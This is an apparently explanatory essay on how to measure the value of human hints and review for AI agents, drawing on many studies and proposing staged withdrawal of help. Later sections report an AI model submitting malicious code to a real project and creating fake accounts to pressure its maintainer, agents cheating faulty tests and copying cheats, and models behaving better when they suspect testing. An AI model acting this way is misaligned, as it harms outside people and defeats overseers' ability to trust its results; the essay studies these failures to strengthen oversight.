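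*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little we can learn from the rate of human involvement alone. A model and a person each controlled a marker in a small maze, and the team succeeded when either marker reached the target. Only one marker could move per turn, and the model decided which. The researchers varied which marker started closer to the target, and also had each model solve 50 mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models solved at least 98% of them, while an older model, Command R, solved 22%.

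When the person had the shorter route, the three strong models gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. When the routes were equal or the model's was shorter, they almost never did. Command R involved the person on about 60–65% of turns regardless of where the two started. A high rate of involvement can therefore mean that the model is using the person well or that it can't do the work. To tell these apart, we need the model's score when it works alone (the unhinted baseline) and some knowledge of where the person has an advantage. Only four people, all co-authors, played the human part, but the argument hardly depends on the sample.

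The maze also shows how someone reading a log can overestimate the human role. Whenever a model handed the first move to the person, it recommended a direction. Anyone counting moves would credit the person with a decision that the model had largely made, although the person was free to ignore the advice.

### Two cases that the gap gets wrong

Suppose an agent prepares a bank's transfers, and a reviewer reads each one before it goes out. She never tells the agent anything, but every month she stops three transfers that would have sent money to the wrong account. Her hint gap is zero, because the agent does the same work with or without her. If the bank ended her reviews because of that, those transfers would go out.

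Suppose an agent repairs 20% of the programs that read a supplier's files, and 80% once a person tells it that the supplier changed its date format in March. The supplier had announced the change on its website, where anyone could have found it with a search engine. The gap is 60 percentage points, but the person who gave the hint didn't need to look at the agent's work, understand it or have any power to stop it.

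The gap alone measures the effect of a piece of help in a particular harness, not human oversight. A defender of the gap has good answers to both cases, but concedes this point in giving them. The first answer is that the gap measures steering, so the reviewer's checking needs a separate measure. The second is that the agent should have had a search engine from the start, which would have raised the baseline and made the gap much smaller. Other experiments are needed to measure what checking adds and to test whether the help had to come from a person.

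### Testing hints and review together

A two-by-two experiment can measure steering and checking on the same tasks. In this invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks with and without a hint, and the results are released with or without review. The reviewer can only accept or reject a result. She accepts every correct result and rejects about three in four of the wrong ones.

| | No review | Review |
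|---|---|---|
| No hint | 60 correct, 40 wrong released | 60 correct, 10 wrong released |
| Hint | 70 correct, 30 wrong released | 70 correct, 8 wrong released |

The hint gap is 10 points in both columns. Review adds no correct results, so a tester who tracks only the success rate will attribute the whole human contribution to hints. But review alone keeps 30 wrong results from going out, while hints alone prevent 10.

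Which contribution is larger depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct result be worth 1, a rejected result 0, and a wrong result that goes out −c. Then:

- value of the hint alone = 10 + 10c
- value of review alone = 30c

Review is worth more than the hint when 30c > 10 + 10c, which simplifies to c > ½. If a wrong result does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, as is surely true of bank transfers, review contributes more than the hint, and the hint gap doesn't measure that contribution. If wrong results are nearly harmless, as with suggestions that somebody will try out anyway, the hint is worth more.

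Hints prevent ten wrong results from going out when nobody reviews the work, but only two when somebody does. Because the effect of hints depends on review, no single figure gives the share of the benefit that comes from hints. A tester should therefore report results for all four combinations of hints and review.

The experiment needs only two sets of runs, with and without hints, because the results the reviewer receives also serve as the results without review. The reviewer should not know which results came from hinted runs, and should not have written the hints, since people are probably slow to see faults in work that followed their own advice. She can only accept or reject each result, because sending one back with a comment such as "the dates are wrong" would give the model a hint and mix the two kinds of oversight again.

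### Replacing the person who writes the hints

The search-engine case suggests another test, which is to change who writes the hints. The tester runs the same tasks with no hints, with a person's hints, and with hints from a model weaker than the one under test. The person and the weaker model get the same material and follow the same rules, and neither sees the solution, for the reasons given earlier.

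Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 tasks alone and 70 with the person's hints. If it solves 69 with the weaker model's hints, the hints helped, but they hardly needed to come from a person. If it solves 62, about eight of the ten points depended on something the weaker model couldn't supply. The replacement should be weak because a strong one might solve the task itself and pass on the solution, which would show only that a better model exists.

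Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HintMR*, come close to running this test. They gave small models step-by-step hints on mathematics problems, typically eight or more per problem. GPT-5.2 wrote some of the hints, which human experts checked and rewrote. Others came from a small model trained to write hints on GPT-5.2's edited examples. This hint-writing model was slightly worse at solving problems than the model in the table below, solving 29 of the 75 NuminaMath problems alone, compared with 33.

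| Source of hints | NuminaMath (75 problems) | MATH-500 (74 problems) | AIME 2024 (29 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 48 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2, with human editing | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Small model trained to write hints | 45 | 63 | 10 |
| The same small model without that training | 32 | 51 | 8 |

On MATH-500, the small writer's hints worked at least as well as GPT-5.2's. On NuminaMath they produced 12 of the 19 extra solutions, and on the harder AIME problems only 4 of 14. Extra attempts don't explain the gains, because taking the most common of eight unhinted answers solved only 36, 52 and 6 problems on MATH-500, NuminaMath and AIME respectively. So a weak model could replace a much stronger hint writer on the easier problems, but not on the hardest ones.

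This isn't quite a comparison between a person and a model. GPT-5.2 had the reference solutions when it wrote its hints, which no supervisor of new work would have. The small writer didn't have them, but it was trained on hints that people had rewritten, so some human skill went into it.

Without its special training, the small model wrote hints that barely helped and sometimes did harm, as the last row of the table shows. They cut another model's score on MATH-500 from 56 problems to 40. The row above shows that good hints often don't need a stronger author, but a tester who tried only the untrained model would conclude that they do. If any replacement keeps the gap open, the person wasn't necessary for those hints, but one failed replacement doesn't show that the person was necessary, because a better one might still succeed. Even the trained model was unreliable. On 15 problems from AIME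 2025, it averaged 9% over eight runs without hints and solved none with its own hints.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, removed people from the hint-writing more completely. They trained small open models to advise larger ones by rewarding advice that led to better results, with no human examples of good advice. On tax calculations, one adviser trained with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. There were only 25 test questions, so this is a gain of four or five. GPT-5.2 also made a first attempt before getting the advice, so some of the gain may come from the chance to revise. That chance alone does not always help, though. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% with an untrained adviser and rose to 76.8% with a trained one.

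People still supplied the tax rules and the right answers for training. But once the adviser exists, nobody has to write advice for the next tax return, so a hint gap of 18 points on that task would not be evidence about a human supervisor. Anthropic's experiment lacked a team with random directions, which would have been a test of this kind.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

In other experiments, people question a model freely and then decide on an answer, so they both steer the model and check its work. The usual measure is whether the person and the model together do better than either does alone.

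*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early example. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. To study it before such systems existed, the researchers used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the people supervising it but less than experts. The supervisors must get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, whose answers are used only for scoring.

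Five people answered 100 exam questions from a test called MMLU with the help of a chat assistant, and then another 100 without it. Five others did the same with questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, from a test called QuALITY. They had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. These are the average scores:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
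| Assistant alone, using the best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs beat the assistant by about ten points on both tests. Participants reported asking for facts before asking for an answer, restarting the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story.

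The averages leave out one person from each group because they scored so well alone (84% and 89%) that the assistant could add little. That was reasonable for studying people who know less than the model. But both scored higher alone than the average human-assistant pair, so an employer might do better to find more people like them. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors usually can't. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method would be good enough for more capable systems.

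### What the people contributed

A person and an assistant can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person can't judge the assistant's work well. Suppose a person knows 43% of the exam answers and guesses among four options on the rest. That person scores about 57% alone, the same as Bowman's participants. The assistant got 57.2% right on its own. If the person keeps the answers they know and accepts the assistant's answer to everything else, the pair would score about 43 + 57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%, almost exactly what the real pairs achieved. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that the assistant does equally well on questions the person knows and doesn't know. Still, this strategy could account for the whole gain.

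*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the strategy in the original transcripts. On the exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. If cross-examining the assistant produced the gain, longer conversations should have led to correct answers more often. A replication with a stronger model had the same pattern.

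The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't fit the story questions, because nobody could know the answers about a story they hadn't read, and the length of the conversation made no difference there. The ten-point gain on the stories is better evidence that people can get more out of a model than it gives when simply asked.

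A person who knows things the model doesn't makes a real contribution, but that contribution shrinks as models learn more. In the calculation above, the person would add less than three points to the score of a model that got 95% right alone, and nothing if they couldn't answer any of the questions it missed.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions chosen so that most participants wouldn't know the answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the models' answers were right exactly 75% of the time.

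In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Chatting raised their accuracy from 55%, barely above guessing, to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answers. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. On questions the model had got wrong, the people who read both arguments did noticeably better than the others, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

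The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of research questions suggested by the model. That group scored 73%, compared with 74% for the group without the list. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

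At 20 minutes per question, the 106 participants who saw the model's answers spent roughly 1,700 hours checking them. They averaged 73%, slightly less than if they had accepted every answer unread, so reporting the hours alone would make the oversight look more effective than it was. A separate group of ten people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but seeing the model's answer first may have lowered the best researchers' scores.

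Both models are now old, and Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested. Other methods, such as structured debates between models, might do better. Still, any study claiming that people improve on a model should have to show that they score higher than they would by accepting whatever the model says.

### Whether people catch the errors that models make

A checker is useful only for errors that the checker can recognize. The term human-AI complementarity describes the hope that people and models make different mistakes, so that combining their judgments beats either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far this holds on 3,957 questions, many of them about oversight itself, such as whether a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. At least three people answered each question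 without seeing the model's answer, and their most common answer counted. Compared with a version of Claude Sonnet, the results divide as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of cases where only the people were right the opportunity, because people could correct the model's errors there. They call the 15.5% where only the model was right the risk, because people would replace right answers with wrong ones. A perfect judge of which answer to trust would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the model and 62.5% for the people, but no such judge was available. The researchers tried 260 combinations of confidence measures and other settings for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the score averaged 0.3 points below the better of the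 two sources.

These figures give a less optimistic version of the two-by-two experiment. People were right on 37% of the questions that the model got wrong, and wrong on 24% of those it got right. A reviewer with those rates would stop about 15 of the 40 wrong results and 14 of the 60 correct ones. Review would then be worth 15c − 14, where c is the harm from a wrong result relative to the value of a correct one, and would beat the hint only if c were above about five. This estimate is somewhat too harsh on reviewers, because a person with a different wrong answer would also reject the model's, and the participants were not specialists. But the assumption that a careful reviewer catches three errors in four and never rejects good work still needs testing.

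AI assistance can make people worse at checking answers while seeming to help. In one condition, a version of Gemini broke each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In another, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, and their accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the drop. Still, an employer who looked only at overall accuracy would have bought the first tool and probably let more of the model's errors through.

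An earlier study found that people added even less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on 1,886 questions. The model scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% in the best combination with people, but the study was far too small to confirm that difference. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. When the model was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers improved people's scores by 17 points on questions it had right but only five points on questions it had wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

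One failure in that study matters particularly for oversight, because people can't catch a problem if the system they are checking decides what they look at. Xu and colleagues had the model divide questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This method got every question wrong on the tests of whether an AI was behaving deceptively. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

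*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from people checking the factual claims of AI systems. Using the AI's rating or the person's, depending on how confident the AI was, worked better than relying on either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they trusted it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. Fact-checking may suit people unusually well because they can compare a claim with a source. Together, the studies suggest that reviewers should form their own view of the evidence before they see the model's opinion.

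The replacement test also works for reviewers, but accuracy alone doesn't show one advantage people have, which is that their errors overlap less with a model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, compared with 0.41 between the models' errors and people's. Picking the correct answer whenever either a person or a model had it would have scored 78–79%, compared with 75% for the two models together. A second model could therefore be as accurate as a human reviewer and still miss more of the first model's errors.

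### Which claims an experiment supports

A claim about oversight is a claim that something people did changed a result. An experiment supports the claim if two of its conditions differ only in what the people did and the tester measured the result in the claim.

| What the tester compared | What the comparison can support |
|---|---|
| Success with and without a hint, with equal attempts and computing | The hint helps on these tasks |
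| A person's hints and a weaker model's or a search engine's | The help had to come from someone more capable than that replacement |
| Wrong results released with and without review, along with correct results rejected | Checking prevents more harm than it causes, at a stated cost per error |
| A person and model together, and the better of the two alone | The combination adds something, which may only be the person's knowledge |
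| The same, on questions where the person knows nothing that the model doesn't | People can judge answers that they couldn't have produced |
| Nothing (a count of hours, approvals or messages) | People were present |

Suppose a company measures a hint gap of 15 points for its program-repair agent. It can say that its engineers' advice yields 15 more working repairs in every 100. Before saying that it needs the engineers to get this gain, it should try hints from a cheaper source. To tell customers that the engineers protect them from bad repairs, it has to compare how many bad repairs reach customers with and without the engineers' review.

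## Predicting what happens when people help less

The program-repair agent makes 55 repairs in 100 with the programmer's hints and 40 without them. Suppose its owner wants to move the programmer to other work. She might draw three forecasts from hint gaps. The first, that the agent will lose about 15 repairs in every 100, is usually sound. The second, that next year's model will make those repairs alone, is partly right. The third, that an agent with a gap of only two points is safe to leave unwatched, doesn't follow from the gap.

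### The same model on the same tasks

The unhinted baseline tests the model without the programmer's help, so it is the natural forecast of how the model would do alone. It is also more reliable than a figure derived from the help itself, such as expert help bits, which implied success rates that were far too low.

The forecast can still be wrong if the trial differs from the real withdrawal. If the tester's hints came from someone who had seen the solutions, the programmer's ordinary remarks were probably worth less than 15 repairs, and the owner will lose less than she expects. If the agent could ask questions during the baseline runs, she will lose more, because nobody will be there to answer once the help is withdrawn. Such questions matter especially for coding agents. According to a summary of Anthropic's autonomy study on a CFA UK forum, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification on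 the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

A small difference in the success rate for each step can become a large difference over a long task. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and an agent completes each step 99% of the time with help and 95% without. The agent finishes the project 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time with help and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% without. If people help with half of the steps, it finishes 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 54% of the time.

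| Steps in the project | Help on every step | Help on half the steps | No help | Gap for the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | – | 95% | 4 points |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 31 points |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 36% | 46 points |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 8% | 53 points |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 1% | 36 points |

The gap shrinks again on very long projects because the agent often fails even with help. A tester who measured only 100-step projects might conclude that the agent depended less on people than it did at 50 steps.

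These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the agent can't repair an error, though real agents often can. If the agent noticed and fixed three quarters of its errors, it would finish the 20-step project 95% of the time with help and 78% without, a gap of 17 points instead of 46. The gap also shrinks when errors occur together. In the extreme case, the unaided agent would get every step wrong in 5% of projects and every step right in the rest, and the gap for the whole project would be the same four points as for a single step. Errors that cause further errors widen the gap, as in the earlier example of an agent whose first changes caused trouble later. It is safest to measure success on whole projects and use the per-step calculation only as a warning.

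It also matters which steps people help with. Suppose that with help, the agent completes each of the 20 steps 99% of the time. Without help, it does equally well on 18 of them but completes each of the other two only 60% of the time. Its unaided average is still 95% per step, and it finishes the project about 30% of the time. Hints on the two hard steps bring that back to 82%, while hints on the other 18 would not help. If the owner cuts the programmer's time in half, the success rate might therefore stay near 82% or fall to about 30%, depending on whether the programmer can tell which steps are hard.

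Tasks tend to change once people trust an agent. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from people using the models differently and not only from better models. If the 20-step project grows to 40 steps, the unaided agent finishes it 13% of the time, instead of the 36% correctly forecast for the shorter project.

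### Whether the next model can do without the hints

Vygotsky expected learners to soon do alone what they can do with help, and this may still hold from one model to its successor. ASI-Bench allows a rough test because Zhou and colleagues ran several models and their successors on the same research tasks in the same harness. Below, the guided score is for a prompt that gives the full procedure, and the unguided score is for a prompt that gives only the goal, the data and the required results.

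| Older and newer model | Guided score | Unguided score | Gap | Share of the old gap that the newer model closed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6 → 62.8 | 29.3 → 40.9 | 28.3 → 21.9 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 52.5 → 72.3 | 31.7 → 40.7 | 20.8 → 31.6 | 43% |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 54.0 → 63.1 | 30.3 → 33.1 | 23.7 → 30.0 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.7 → K3, in Claude Code | 44.4 → 55.8 | 19.8 → 27.8 | 24.7 → 28.0 | 33% |
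| Kimi K2.7 → K3, in Kimi Code | 30.0 → 56.2 | 15.7 → 28.2 | 14.3 → 28.0 | 87% |

Every newer model did better alone than the older one had, but none matched the older model's guided score. Kimi K3 came within two points of it in Kimi Code, where K2.7 had done unusually badly even with the procedure. In the other four pairs, the newer model closed between 12% and 43% of the gap between the older model's unguided and guided scores.

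The gap also grew in four of the five pairs, because the guided scores rose faster than the unguided ones. It shrank only for the GPT pair, whose two models used the same reasoning setting. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The Opus 5 score comes from a single run, and only the increases for GLM and for Kimi in Kimi Code are much larger than the variation between runs. But there is no sign of a general decline in the benefit from a full procedure.

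The gap can grow even when a model gets better at working alone. Opus 5 scored nine points higher than Opus 4.8 without guidance, and also made far better use of the procedure. As a share of the guided score, the gap changed by about five percentage points or less in every pair except GPT's, where it fell from 49% to 35%. Measuring the gap in points would therefore suggest that dependence was rising in most model families, even though the share changed little.

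The results are more encouraging for help smaller than a full procedure. When told which method to use but given no procedure, GPT-5.5 scored 35.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 36.3. Their successors scored 40.9 and 40.7 without being told the method, and the newer model also beat the older model's hinted score in the other three pairs. One model generation was therefore enough to replace a small hint, though not a full procedure. The hinted scores were not hard to beat, since naming the method had added at most six points for any of the older models.

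Guided scores help predict which systems will do better without guidance. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, the guided and unguided scores have a correlation of about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A system that scores ten points higher with the procedure tends to score about eight points higher without it. The gap between the two scores has a correlation of only about 0.28 with the unguided score, and systems with larger gaps unexpectedly did slightly better alone. A small gap can mean that a system needs little help or that it can't use the help. The two smallest gaps belong to the two systems with the lowest unguided scores, and the next smallest belongs to the system with the highest.

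The correlation of 0.94 slightly overstates the evidence, because several models appear more than once, in different harnesses or at different reasoning settings. The systems were also tested at about the same time, so the correlation doesn't show that a model's guided score today predicts next year's unguided score, and five pairs are too few to settle that question.

Other evidence over time is mostly about what models can do without help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one Anthropic experiment, Claude matched human researchers' judgment about the next step at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It also reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In the compounding example, doubling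 the number of steps while keeping the same overall success rate means halving the failure rate per step, from 5% to about 2.5%. If the doubling continues, many of today's small hints will soon be unnecessary for today's tasks, particularly where a person mainly contributes knowledge that newer models also have.

People tend to give a better model harder work, and nobody knows how many hints that work will need. Some hints also contain facts that even a better model would have to ask for, as in HiL-Bench.

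### Needing little help and behaving well

The hint gap measures whether a model can complete a task, but safety also depends on what the model is willing to do to complete it. Whether or not an agent needs help, it may respect every limit or break rules whenever they are in its way.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment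 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. When an agent's history gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue with simulated tools so it could do no damage. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

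These additions work like hints. After about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The explicit ban worked much better than the facts, but not well enough to be reliable. A supervisor who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have got the right answer but learned little about what it was going to do. Reading its reasoning might not have helped either, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers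 keep such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. Four of the models also appear in ASI-Bench:

| Model | Drop in ASI-Bench score without the procedure | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.8 points | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.9 points | 7% |
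| GPT-5.5 | 28.3 points | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6 points | 1% |

Of the four models, the two whose performance dropped less without guidance attacked more often. Anyone who had used the size of that drop to decide which of these models to leave unsupervised would have chosen the wrong two. However, four models are too few to establish a rule, and research tasks are very different from hacking challenges.

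A more capable model can behave worse because it faces fewer obstacles. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical barrier, such as being unable to create an account. For the other five models, the main reason was that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5's 1%. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked in 7% of runs. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32%, but its behaviour is hard to interpret because it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 attacked in 60%.

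Later Anthropic models did much better, with Mythos 5.1 attacking in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also recognized far more often than Mythos 5 that someone might be testing them, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would remain when the models didn't think they were being tested, and that difference would matter in unsupervised work.

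### How cheating can shrink the gap

Misconduct can also distort the hint gap. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the test's expected output.

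Suppose a tester counts successes using tests that a model can cheat. Without cheating, the model solves 60 of 100 tasks alone and 75 with hints, a gap of 15 points. If it cheats to pass half of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it appears to solve 80 alone and 87 or 88 with hints. The gap falls to about 7.5 points, so the model looks half as dependent on people even though it is no better at the work. Using tests the model can't see, or having a person read a sample of the successes, would protect against this.

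A single sentence changed the agents' behavior. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents working in teams without this sentence or any earlier work to look at, four of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and contained nothing about how to solve the problem, so someone writing hints to improve success could easily have included it.

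Checking didn't fully stop cheating from spreading between agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in a record that other agents could read. Of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 (34%) cheated. Vaid describes rejection as offering little protection, which is slightly harsh, since almost every agent copied a cheat when the record listed it as accepted. But 34% is well above the 7% of agents that cheated when working alone in another experiment. An owner could remove rejected work from the shared record, though Vaid didn't test whether that stops the spread.

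Warnings worked better when they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater's code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two messages. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning. All the agents already had the rule in their instructions, so an early reminder had an effect beyond that of the instructions alone.

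People who supervise agents also give such reminders, and withdrawing hints would remove them along with the technical advice. A hint gap based only on success would not reflect the reminders' value and could even make them look harmful, because an agent that obeys the reminder fails the faulty test. The tester should therefore record misconduct separately, with and without each kind of remark.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

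### Overseers who are rarely needed

People change when they rarely have to help an agent, and the forecasts so far don't account for this. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something unusual happens. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use. The unusual situation then demands more skill than ordinary work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

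In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in simulated baggage. When half of the bags contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one bag in 100 did, they missed 30%. As an agent improves and its errors become rarer, a person reviewing its work may also miss a larger share of them.

The agent's improvement still leaves users better off on average, even though the reviewer is less attentive. If 45 repairs in 100 are faulty and the reviewer misses 7% of them, about three faulty repairs get through. If one in 100 is faulty and she misses 30%, an average of 0.3 get through. Users are worse off only if the remaining faults are much more harmful than the earlier ones, or if the agent suddenly gets worse and the reviewer takes a while to notice.

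Skill may decline as well as attention. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the tool at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But the Turkish students who practised with a chatbot also did worse in their exam.

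Supervisors of coding agents may be at particular risk of losing their skills. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers and found that they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn how the company's code works. A person needs those skills to notice a bad repair, or to write a useful hint when the agent is stuck. The company says greater use of AI raises questions about how to maintain technical expertise, but the survey doesn't measure whether anyone's skills have declined.

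People's role in the work can shrink quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If people led the rest, their share fell from nearly all of the work to about three quarters in six months. Companies usually take longer than that to rotate staff or redesign training.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, which suggests that the term is open to interpretation. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, and people still supervised the work. Like a count of approvals, the 26% describes who did what, without a comparison to the same research done unsupervised. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined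 how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Withdrawing help in steps

To find out what will happen when people help less, an owner can reduce their help gradually and watch what changes. Reducing hints and review separately lets her tell which one caused a change. Reducing hints first is safer because a reviewer is still there to catch most of the extra mistakes.

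This is one possible plan for the program-repair agent, with 400 programs in each stage:

| Stage | Who gets hints | What a person reviews before release | When to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every program | Every repair | – |
| 2 | A random half of the programs | Every repair | The half without hints yields at least 10 fewer repairs per 100 |
| 3 | No programs | Every repair | Success is at least 10 points below stage 1 |
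| 4 | Whatever level has passed | A random half, with a later audit of the rest | The audit finds more faulty repairs than the owner agreed to accept |
| 5 | The same level | A random tenth, with a later audit of a sample | The same, or the reviewer catches fewer than 10 of 20 planted faults |

The random halves in stage 2 keep the comparison fair even if the programs get harder over time. With 200 programs in each half, a true gap of 15 points would trigger the rule about 85% of the time, and a hint that made no difference would trigger it about 2% of the time. So this agent will most likely go back to stage 1. The owner can then look for a source of the same help that takes less human effort, such as a file that lists the suppliers' date formats, and try stage 2 again. If the agent keeps notes, she should also decide whether it may keep notes from hinted work, and make the same choice when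 she withdraws the hints for real.

The owner should set every limit before the first stage, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. She should also require more evidence for moving forward than for going back, because an unnecessary return to hints wastes some of the programmer's time, but moving forward too soon may do users much more harm.

The rule for stopping the withdrawal of human help should be stricter for misconduct than for lost success. One serious case, such as an attempt to get around a security control, should end the withdrawal at any stage. Seeing no such cases is weak evidence that they are rare unless the number of tasks is large. If an agent completes n tasks without one, the owner can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 tasks and 0.1% after 3,000. An agent that attacked at Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% would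 have about a 41% chance of completing 300 tasks without an attack. The agent's access should therefore stay the same throughout, and technical limits should prevent serious damage even when nobody is watching. Simulated tests are the right way to look for rare and dangerous behaviour, even though some models recognize them.

Records from the stages with full review show how many faulty repairs would have gone out without it. A bank could work this out from its reviewer's log without sending any wrong transfers. Reducing review shows whether the agent or the reviewer behaves differently when checks are rare. The owner should choose which repairs to check only after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't learn which ones will be checked.

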